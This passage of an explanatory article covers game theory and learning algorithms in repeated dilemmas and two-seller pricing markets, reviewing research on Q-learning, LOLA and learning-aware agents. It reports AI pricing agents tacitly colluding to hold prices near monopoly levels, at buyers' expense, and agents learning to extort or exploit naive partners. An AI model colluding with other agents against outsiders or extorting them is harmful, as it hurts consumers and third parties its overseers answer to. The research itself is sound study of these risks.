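# Why learning agents settle into cooperation with each other, and when that harms third parties

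## Repeated games, learning agents and the people outside the game

A learning agent is a program that chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts how often it chooses that action. Online sellers use such programs to set prices, advertisers use them to bid, and researchers have had them play simple games against one another for decades. Each agent usually learns only to increase its own reward. Yet agents that repeatedly meet the same rivals often end up cooperating, in the sense that they all earn more than they would from all-out rivalry. For example, sellers hold prices above the competitive level, or bidders keep their bids low. This sometimes harms people outside the interaction, typically buyers or auctioneers.

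Economists knew about tacit collusion among human sellers long before software set any prices. In tacit collusion, high prices rest on the way rivals respond to one another, without communication or agreement. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, American law has banned backroom deals for well over a century, on the assumption that fair prices would follow. Pricing programs make no such deals, but when Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market, the programs came to charge high prices with no instruction to do so. Automated pricing was already common by then. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cites a count of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015, in which more than a third of the vendors used it.

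### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The usual model of a conflict between private and joint gain is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
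|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who each reason correctly about their own payoff earn 1 each, though both would have earned 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

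Repetition changes the players' incentives because each can make its later moves depend on what the other did earlier. If both know which round is last, they defect in it, because no later move can respond to a defection. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most work therefore assumes that the players never know a round to be the last, and weights the next round's reward by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. δ can represent either patience or the probability that another round will follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the choice makes little mathematical difference.

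Now consider a player who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger, the harshest of the trigger strategies. Let C be the payoff per period while both cooperate, N the payoff per period under punishment, and D the payoff in the single period in which a player defects against a cooperator. (D is the whole payoff of that period, 5 in the table, and not the extra 2 on top of C.) Cooperating for ever is worth

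C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ),

while defecting now and taking the punishment ever after is worth

D + δN / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later period, C − N. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value, cooperation and defection are worth the same. Cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6, and defection is worth 5 now plus later payoffs worth 1.

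Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that patient players in a repeated game, or supergame, can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some one-shot Nash equilibrium does, by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently after a defection. The threat is credible because once the others play that equilibrium, no player can do better by playing anything else. Dilip Abreu (1988) replaced permanent reversion with calibrated punishments that restart if any player fails to carry them out. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels facing uncertain demand, where a price war can break out even though nobody has cheated.

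All of this belongs to a family of results that go by the name of the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version that matters most here, for players who are patient but still discount the future. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it defends itself as well as it can. In the dilemma above the floor is 1, since a player can always defect. With two players, any feasible pair of average payoffs above both floors can arise in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1, and the threats behind it are ones the punisher would want to carry out. (With three or more players the proof needs a further technical condition.)

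That leaves a wide range of outcomes. Mutual cooperation in every round qualifies, with each player averaging 3. One player can also always cooperate while the other defects every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is 1. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which outcome a particular pair will reach, or describe how players who start out knowing nothing about the game or each other would arrive at any of them.

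There is a computational reason to doubt that they always could. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews evidence that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. Many simple learners do reach a looser coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play, possibly with correlated moves, from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The learners that reach it have vanishing regret, where regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action throughout if its rivals' actions had stayed the same.

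Because of the last condition in that definition, players can have high regret even when they cooperate successfully. Two grim-trigger players who cooperate for a hundred rounds earn 300 each. Either would have earned 500 by always defecting against the same hundred cooperative moves, so each has a regret of 2 per round, even though a real defection would have brought retaliation at once. A learner that drives this measure to zero must all but stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, so low regret can come with a worse outcome for the players.

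### A market with two sellers

Much of the research on pricing agents uses one small market, which Calvano and colleagues took as their baseline. Two firms sell similar products and set prices at the same moment in each period. Buyers divide between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing according to a logit formula, a standard way of turning the appeal of several options into shares. Firm 1's share of customers is

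q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ],

and firm 2's share follows by swapping the two prices. The quality of each product, a, is 2, and p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures differentiation: the closer it comes to 0, the more readily buyers switch to whichever product is cheaper. The outside option a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. It is 0, which makes the last term in the denominator equal to 1. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit per period is (p − 1) × q.

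If the firms set prices only once, both charge about 1.473 in the Nash equilibrium. This competitive price is well above cost because the products differ, so a firm that raises its price a little keeps most of its customers. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.925, the joint-monopoly price. A supra-competitive price is any price above 1.473, whatever the reason for it. The table gives the outcome for one seller at these benchmarks and at two other points, all calculated from the formula.

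| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's share of customers | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| Both halfway between the benchmarks | 1.699 | 1.699 | 0.435 | 0.304 |
| Both at the joint-monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |
| Best one-period undercut of a monopoly-pricing rival | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.622 | 0.412 |

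If the firms in this market could choose only between prices of 1.473 and 1.925, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm would earn 0.368 if it charged the low price and its rival the high one, 0.337 if both charged the high price, 0.223 if both charged the low price, and 0.118 if it charged the high price and its rival the low one. These profits have the same order as the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

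The trigger condition carries over as well. Cooperation means the joint-monopoly price, punishment means the competitive price for ever, and the most tempting defection is the undercut to 1.662. To four decimals the threshold is

(0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39,

which agrees with the figure of about 40 per cent that Calvano and colleagues report. Their baseline sets δ at 0.95, so impatience is no obstacle to collusion in it. A more modest cartel needs even less patience. For two firms defending the halfway price of 1.699, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.17. At δ = 0.95, every price from the competitive one up to the monopoly one is an equilibrium of the repeated market under some trigger strategy, which is the folk theorem's problem of abundance again.

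Researchers report how far a pair of agents has climbed between the two benchmarks on one of two scales. The profit index is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

and the price index is

(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

Calvano and colleagues use the profit version of the index. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), an attempt to replicate and re-examine their results, uses the price version. Both scales run from 0 at the competitive outcome to 1 at joint monopoly, but they differ in between because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Two firms at the halfway price have a price index of 0.5 and a profit index of about 0.71, and a price index of two thirds corresponds to a profit index of about 0.86. A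 reader who compares a profit index from one article with a price index from another may therefore see a disagreement that does not exist.

Neither index shows why prices are high. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word collusion for prices that rest on a reward-punishment scheme, in which the programs respond to a break from cooperation by making it unprofitable and later return to cooperating. Two programs that had merely failed to discover the benefits of undercutting could get the same score.

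### Players and outsiders

Buyers appear in this market only as a formula. They choose no strategy and have no payoff, so when both sellers raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.925, every player in the model gains. "Cooperation" describes only the players' payoffs. An outsider, or third party, is anyone affected by the agents' joint behaviour who is neither one of the interacting agents nor the party whose reward an agent maximises. A shop's customer is therefore an outsider, while a shop that runs a pricing program is not, because the program works for the shop's profit.

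Two stories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma illustrate this point, though the entry tells them for another purpose. In one, Tanya and Cinque have been caught after robbing a bank, and both will get token sentences if both keep silent. In the other, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would do best to get the other's cap while keeping their own. Both stories are prisoner's dilemmas with the same ordering of payoffs. The robbers' silence harms the bank and anyone with an interest in seeing robbers convicted, while the exchange of caps harms nobody. This difference can't be found in the payoff table, because the table leaves out the people outside the game.

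Researchers who want AI agents to cooperate have acknowledged for some time that cooperation can harm outsiders. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, lists harm to those "excluded from the cooperating set" among the possible downsides of success, as when criminals come to trust one another through darkweb reputation systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, but notes that the word has no universal definition. Older uses tend to imply secrecy and rule-breaking, and it is hard to ascribe intent to a basic trading program. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of getting language-model agents to cooperate in social dilemmas, also warns that cooperation among agents who disregard everyone else's interests can lower collective welfare.

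### How a Q-learning agent learns

Someone who knows the game can easily write down a grim trigger, but a pricing program may start with no information about demand or its rival and no built-in concept of punishment. In this setting, researchers have studied Q-learning most closely. Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989 for a single agent in a fixed environment.

The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every action a in every situation, or state, s. The entry is a running estimate of the total discounted reward if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can from then on. In the two-seller market, an action is a price, and the state is the pair of prices the firms charged in the previous period. A seller could not punish a price cut without a record of those prices. The baseline allows 15 prices, spaced evenly from about 1.43 to about 1.97, so there are 15 × 15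 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

After each period the agent revises one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ].

The reward the agent has just received is π, and the new state is s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest estimate in that state across all available actions a′, which measures how good the agent currently expects that state to be. The discount factor δ sets how much that value counts relative to the immediate reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new value in the square brackets. When α is 0.15, the old estimate keeps 85 per cent of its weight.

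An example from the prisoner's dilemma shows how a later penalty can lower the estimated value of defecting. Take α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose the agent faces a grim-trigger opponent. Both cooperated last round, and the agent's table lists the value of defecting now as 50. The agent defects and collects 5, the highest payoff in the game, but its opponent will now defect for ever. Suppose the agent has already learned that this new state is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. The revised estimate for defecting is 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × (5 + 0.95 × 20) = 46.1, lower than before despite the high immediate payoff. Repeated experience would push it down towards 24. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60, so an agent whose table had converged on these values would cooperate, even though its code contains no concept of retaliation.

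To get there, the agent has to try defecting more than once. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate could settle early on a mediocre one and never learn the value of the others. Q-learning programs therefore explore by sometimes choosing an action at random, even if it looks inferior. Calvano and colleagues let the probability of a random choice decline over time as e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β sets the rate of decline. In the experiment they analyse most closely, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so an agent still picks its price at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about one time in fifty after a million. Exploring reduces the agent's profit during that time. It also makes learning harder for the rival, which can't predict the random price changes.

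Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a lone agent in an environment that never changes, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state often enough. The proof no longer applies when a second agent is learning, because the profit from charging 1.80 depends on what the rival charges, and the rival keeps revising its own table. Old evidence becomes outdated but still affects the agent's estimates. Under purely random play, a given table entry comes up about once in 3,375 periods, so revising it ten times takes some 34,000 periods. At a learning rate of 0.15, the starting estimate still carries a fifth of the weight after those ten revisions, and the newer evidence comes from a rival that may since have changed its behaviour several times.

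Each agent is learning to respond to another agent whose behavior keeps changing because it is learning too. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that no general theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will settle on stable strategies, or that those strategies will be best responses to each other. Researchers therefore have to run the programs, wait until updates to the agents' tables no longer change their choices, and examine what the agents have learned.

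## Learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the easiest game in which to study why learning agents settle into cooperation. Each agent has only two actions, so its whole strategy fits on one line of a table. The players' choices affect nobody else, and researchers usually want the agents to cooperate.

### One round of memory

An agent with no memory can't punish, because it plays the same way whether its rival has just cooperated or defected. Pairs of memoryless learners sometimes cooperate anyway, because of errors in their estimates. An agent that remembers the last round can choose its move separately for each of that round's four possible outcomes. The table shows three strategies of this type.

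| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Only the rival cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Grim trigger (one-round memory)** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Against a rival that defects forever, it works like a grim trigger. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), it therefore deters permanent defection under the same condition, δ ≥ 1/2.

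But tit-for-tat also forgives, and a rival can take advantage of that by defecting every second round. It earns 5, then 0 while it cooperates and takes its punishment, then 5 again, which is worth

5 + 0δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ²).

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in every round is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 5 / (1 − δ²), so cooperating is at least as good only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, permanent defection is worth 6.5, cooperation 7.5 and alternation about 7.8. Above δ = 2/3, tit-for-tat deters alternation, but when both players use it, a player whose opponent defects once would do better to forgive than to retaliate. Retaliating starts an alternation worth 5 / (1 − δ²) to the retaliator, while forgiving restores a payoff of 3 in every round.

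Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. The name comes from the payoffs, since an agent repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep taking turns to defect. This quick recovery also makes the punishment weak. A defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so with these payoffs the strategy does not deter defection at any δ below 1. It deters defection only when the payoff from mutual cooperation is high enough relative to the payoffs from defection.

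### Q-learners and people in the same game

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites ran early experiments with Q-learners in this game in 1996. They varied how long the agents explored and whether they stored their estimates in tables or neural networks. The agents learned to play well against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent, but had much more trouble when the opponent was learning too.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the game. In every version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 50, the cooperator earned 12, and two defectors earned 25 each. The versions combined a reward for mutual cooperation of 32, 40 or 48 with a δ of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which for the people was the probability of another round. In each version, 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory trained until their strategies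 had stayed the same for 100 million rounds or they had played a billion rounds in total. The researchers then counted how often the agents cooperated over the next 1,000 rounds. The human figures come from 240 new participants and from earlier laboratory experiments. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, first for the Q-learners and then for the people.

| δ | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
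|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| **0.75** | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| **0.90** | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| **0.95** | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40. With that reward, a grim trigger would sustain cooperation at any δ above 0.4, yet the Q-learners almost never cooperated. These agents can therefore fail to learn cooperation even when a cooperative equilibrium exists.

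More exploration raised the Q-learners' cooperation rate at some rewards and lowered it at another. In the baseline, a learner visits each table entry about 20 times through random choices alone. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, the Q-learners then cooperated more than people at δ = 0.95 for rewards of 40 and 48, by two to four percentage points. With a reward of 32, however, their cooperation rate fell from 38 to about 8 per cent.

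People and Q-learners also used different strategies to cooperate. When δ was at least 0.9 and the reward at least 40, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the strategies that the researchers estimated for people. Q-learners hardly ever learned grim trigger. Some learned tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, but with a reward of 48 and δ = 0.95, 64 per cent learned a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift. An agent using this strategy cooperates only after both players have defected, so two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

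Punishment does not sustain this pattern. A player that defected in the cooperative rounds would earn 50 instead of 48, and its partner would defect in the next round either way. Kasberger and colleagues trace the strategy to the learning process. If both agents begin by always defecting, their estimated value of defecting after mutual defection can fall below their estimate for cooperating, which they have hardly tried. If both switch to cooperating at about the same time, each receives 48, which reinforces the switch. Exploration may then end before either agent learns that it could earn more.

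More exploration made this strategy rarer and win-stay lose-shift more common in the versions with high rewards and high δ. But with a reward of 32 and δ = 0.95, 92 per cent of the heavily exploring agents always defected. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium in that version too, but their payoffs don't support this. A player who defects once and is then punished for a round earns 50 + 25 = 75, while one who cooperates in both rounds earns 32 + 32 = 64, so the agents had good reason not to settle on win-stay lose-shift.

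The human players met a new partner after each repeated game, while each Q-learner trained with a single partner. When the researchers rematched the Q-learners within groups of ten, cooperation fell below 10 per cent except at δ = 0.95 with a reward of at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim triggers. This suggests that two agents can develop a pattern that works only because they learned it together.

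### Algorithms and people as sellers

The ranking of people and programs reverses in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), a market experiment designed to resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Two or three firms with no costs sell the same product, and each chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 4, buy from the cheapest firm, and firms that tie for the lowest price share the buyers. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 4.

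With two firms, Q-learners reached an average price of 3.97, while pairs of people averaged 2.14 in their first repeated game and 2.84 in their third. A price of 2 is also an equilibrium of the two-firm market played once, so the 2.14 may involve little collusion. With three firms, Q-learners averaged 2.26, while groups of people averaged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third.

In 81.4 per cent of the two-firm simulations, the programs' strategies made undercutting unprofitable. The most common strategy was a version of win-stay lose-shift, which charges 4 if all firms charged 4 or all charged 1 in the previous period, and otherwise charges 1. All of the 100 programs that scored best on a combined measure of profit and resistance to exploitation had learned exactly this rule. The rule deters undercutting with two firms because each earns 240 over two periods at the monopoly price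 of 4, while a firm that undercuts to 3 earns 180 and then 30 in the punishment period, or 210 in total. With three firms, each earns only 160 over two periods at the monopoly price, while a firm that undercuts earns 180 and then 20, or 200 in total. One period of punishment is therefore not enough to deter undercutting with three firms, which may help to explain the lower prices.

Werner also put the best-performing program, with its strategy fixed, into markets with people. With one person and one program, the average price was 2.61, about the same as with two people. With three sellers, the average price was 1.86 when all were people, 1.32 when the program replaced one of them, and 2.48 when it replaced two.

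These results are consistent with the smaller human advantage that Kasberger and colleagues found at high δ and high rewards. Werner set δ at 0.95 and chose settings under which the programs explored for a very long time, the conditions in which Q-learners did best in the dilemma. Unlike the dilemma, this market has third parties. Buyers who value the product at 4 gain only 0.03 when they buy it at 3.97.

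### Why independent gradient learners defect

Many modern agents use a policy gradient instead of a table of estimated values. A policy-gradient learner stores its strategy as a set of numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most increases its expected reward. In the repeated dilemma, a learner that remembers only the previous round needs just five probabilities, which are its chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes.

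Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the parameters of the two agents, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected discounted reward. An ordinary, or naive, learner makes the update

new θ₁ = θ₁ + step size × ∂V₁/∂θ₁.

The derivative measures how V₁ responds to a small change in θ₁ while θ₂ stays fixed. The learner accounts for how its rival's current strategy responds to its moves, but not for how its own play will change what the rival learns next.

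A simplified case shows why this usually leads to defection. Suppose a very patient agent cooperates with the same probability c in every round. If its rival cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does, the agent's average payoff is 3 − 1.5c, so every update reduces c. Against tit-for-tat, the average is 1 + 3c − c², which rises as c increases to 1. At the start of training, however, the rival's strategy is roughly random. If both agents cooperate about half the time, cooperating more raises the agent's payoff only if the rival is at least about 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Random strategies rarely respond that strongly, so both agents drift towards defection. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

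*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 50 training runs on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of δ = 0.96. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round, and mutual defection gives each −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

### Learning that anticipates the rival's learning

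Foerster and colleagues proposed a method, LOLA for short, that adds the missing influence to the update. The agent begins by predicting how a naive rival would next change its parameters:

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the rival's step size and V₂ its expected reward. The agent then tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own reward after the rival's update, instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). For a small update, this is approximately

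V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

A merely predictive agent would treat Δθ₂ as given and prepare the best reply to it. LOLA uses the fact that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, a point that *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also stresses in its account of the method. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction of the update:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains when the rival's strategy changes, for example towards more cooperation. The last factor measures how a change in the agent's own strategy would alter the rival's next update. Foerster and colleagues ignore how ∂V₁/∂θ₂ changes with θ₁. With several parameters, the products are between vectors and matrices.

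In the simplified case, the agent gains if its rival raises c. It can encourage this by cooperating more after the rival cooperates and less after the rival defects, which makes cooperation more profitable for the rival. LOLA therefore pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat, even though the agent's reward includes no term for fairness or the rival's payoff.

Pairs of LOLA agents with exact derivatives averaged −1.06 per round, and Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for naive pairs. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and the probability of tit-for-tat was 66 per cent.

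A LOLA agent also does well against a naive one, but the naive agent does less well. In another set of exact calculations, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its naive partner −1.54. The partner was still better off than in a naive pair, where each agent averaged −1.99. Two LOLA agents each averaged −1.04, so in this game either member of a naive pair would gain by switching to LOLA, and the other would then gain by switching too. Foerster and colleagues also tested a more elaborate agent that assumes its rival uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it averaged −1.17, which is worse than it would have done with ordinary LOLA.

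The basic LOLA method requires access to the rival's parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to provide. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested a version that estimates the rival's strategy from its moves. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other agent's colour takes 2 points from that agent. Naive learners ignored colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate the rival's strategy, the figure fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected of an agent that ignores colour.

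The method is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly predicts that the other will make a naive update. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent assumes that it can shape the other without adapting in return. The extra term can also push the agents away from a stable point where they should have stopped. According to *LOQA* (2024), which introduces a later method of the same family, COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent, while another successor, SOS, blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has stronger convergence guarantees.

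### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to shape a rival's learning without seeing its parameters or differentiating through its updates. The agent's memory lasts through a long series of games. A naive rival updates its strategy after each batch of games in the series, so the agent can observe how the rival's behaviour changes. The agent updates only at the end of the series, using its total reward, which includes any later benefit from early moves that taught the rival to cooperate.

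A rival that learns from many parallel games barely reacts to one move in one of them, so the learning rule has to add up these small effects across the whole batch. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game too much weight relative to later ones. When Meulemans and colleagues used M-FOS to train the same neural networks, the whole group ended up defecting.

When the new agents faced only naive learners, they learned extortion, a type of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner cooperates just often enough that its rival's best reply is to always cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. Against this strategy, a rival averages 1.91 per round if it always cooperates but only 1 if it always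 defects. The rival therefore learns to cooperate, and the extortioner then averages 3.73 per round.

Two extortioners of this kind do badly together, because once both defect in the same round, they never cooperate again. But each also makes it profitable for the other to cooperate more. When Meulemans and colleagues took learning-aware agents that had practised extortion on naive learners and trained them against each other, both moved towards full cooperation. In mixed groups, where every agent trained against both naive and learning-aware partners, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another even if they had started by always defecting. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. No agent in such a group visibly learns during a series of games, so the agents never discover that their moves can influence what others learn.

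This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent calculates its influence on an imaginary naive learner that starts with the actual rival's parameters. If the agent looks only a few updates ahead, that learner still resembles the rival, so the agent's updates reflect both the incentive to extort and the resistance of another extortioner. In the tests by Meulemans and colleagues, agents that looked many updates ahead tried to extort each other and earned little.

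The approach also worked in a simplified two-player game in which agents harvest apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can temporarily freeze each other. The learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained by earlier methods. They still exploited naive partners by getting them to do more of the cleaning.

### Training with varied partners

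All of this required two types of agent, one of which updated more slowly than the other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played 100-round games, half against another learner and half against a fixed strategy whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn at random. The agents weren't told which type of partner they faced, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves and adapt before the game ended.

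Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, with results averaged over ten training runs. This held both for a standard policy-gradient method and for a new one in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours moves with better predicted outcomes. (A known final round should in theory unravel cooperation, but Weis and colleagues judged 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.)

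To study the steps of this process separately, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner and move towards the best reply within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because a partner can steer an agent that adapts to its behaviour. When two such extortioners trained together, each steered the other towards cooperation during the game, and their updates between games then made the change permanent.

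Without the random partners, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues kept the random partners but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. An agent with that information doesn't need to infer anything from its partner's moves, so the partner can no longer use those moves to influence it. This is good evidence that adaptation during the game matters for cooperation here, not just exposure to a wider range of behaviour.

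Weis and colleagues expect the method to scale because large language models already adapt to what they have just seen and train on varied material. But their evidence comes from small networks in a two-player dilemma, and some groups of language-model agents defect from the start. Not every type of learner needs variety, either. The Q-learners in Werner's two-firm market trained only against each other and still reached almost the monopoly price.

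## Whether Q-learning sellers punish price cuts in a two-firm market

Werner's market has only six prices, and one sentence can describe the rule that his most successful programs learned. The market of Calvano and colleagues has 15, so an agent's strategy is a list of 225 prices, one for each possible pair of previous prices. Because reading the list doesn't explain why prices stay high, Calvano and colleagues ran experiments on their trained agents. They concluded that each agent keeps its price up because its rival would punish a cut, and other researchers have disputed this ever since.

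### How far prices rose

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters. At the start of a session, each agent's table contained the profits it could expect if its rival priced at random. The two agents then played each other until neither had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods. Nearly every session reached this point, after about 400,000 periods when the agents explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

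The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the learning rates and exploration schedules tested. At the settings examined most closely, a learning rate of 0.15 and a β of 4 × 10⁻⁶, it was 0.85. In 28 per cent of sessions both agents settled on the same constant price, and in 37 per cent they settled on different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

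If punishment keeps prices high, agents that have no memory or care little about the future should price competitively, and they roughly did. The competitive price falls between two points on the price grid, and two firms that both round it up have a profit index of 0.12. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than that. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit index fell from 0.85 to 0.16. The index rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

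Profits also fell with more firms, with the index at 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four. Part of this decline came from poorer learning. An agent's table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, but the amount of exploration stayed the same. With more exploration, the index for three firms rose to about 0.75.

When Calvano and colleagues cut one firm's unit cost from 1 to 0.25, the profit index fell only to 0.71, although economists usually expect differences between firms to make collusion harder. Such firms have to agree on how to divide the profit as well as on how high to set prices. Maximising joint profit would have required the lower-cost firm to sell more and the higher-cost firm to sell less, but the agents settled on prices that gave the higher-cost firm the larger proportional gain.

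Random swings in demand reduced the index to between 0.70 and 0.80. Collusion weakened most when a firm entered and left the market at random. The index then fell below 0.60, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

### A forced price cut, period by period

To test whether undercutting would be profitable, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of agents that had finished training and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. Both agents then went back to following their learned strategies. The table shows the average results when both had been charging 1.78, the most common shared price, and one was forced down to 1.58, close to the most profitable cut for a single period. The profits are calculated from the demand formula at these average prices.

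| Period | Price of the agent that cut | Rival's price | Profit of the agent that cut | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the cut** | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
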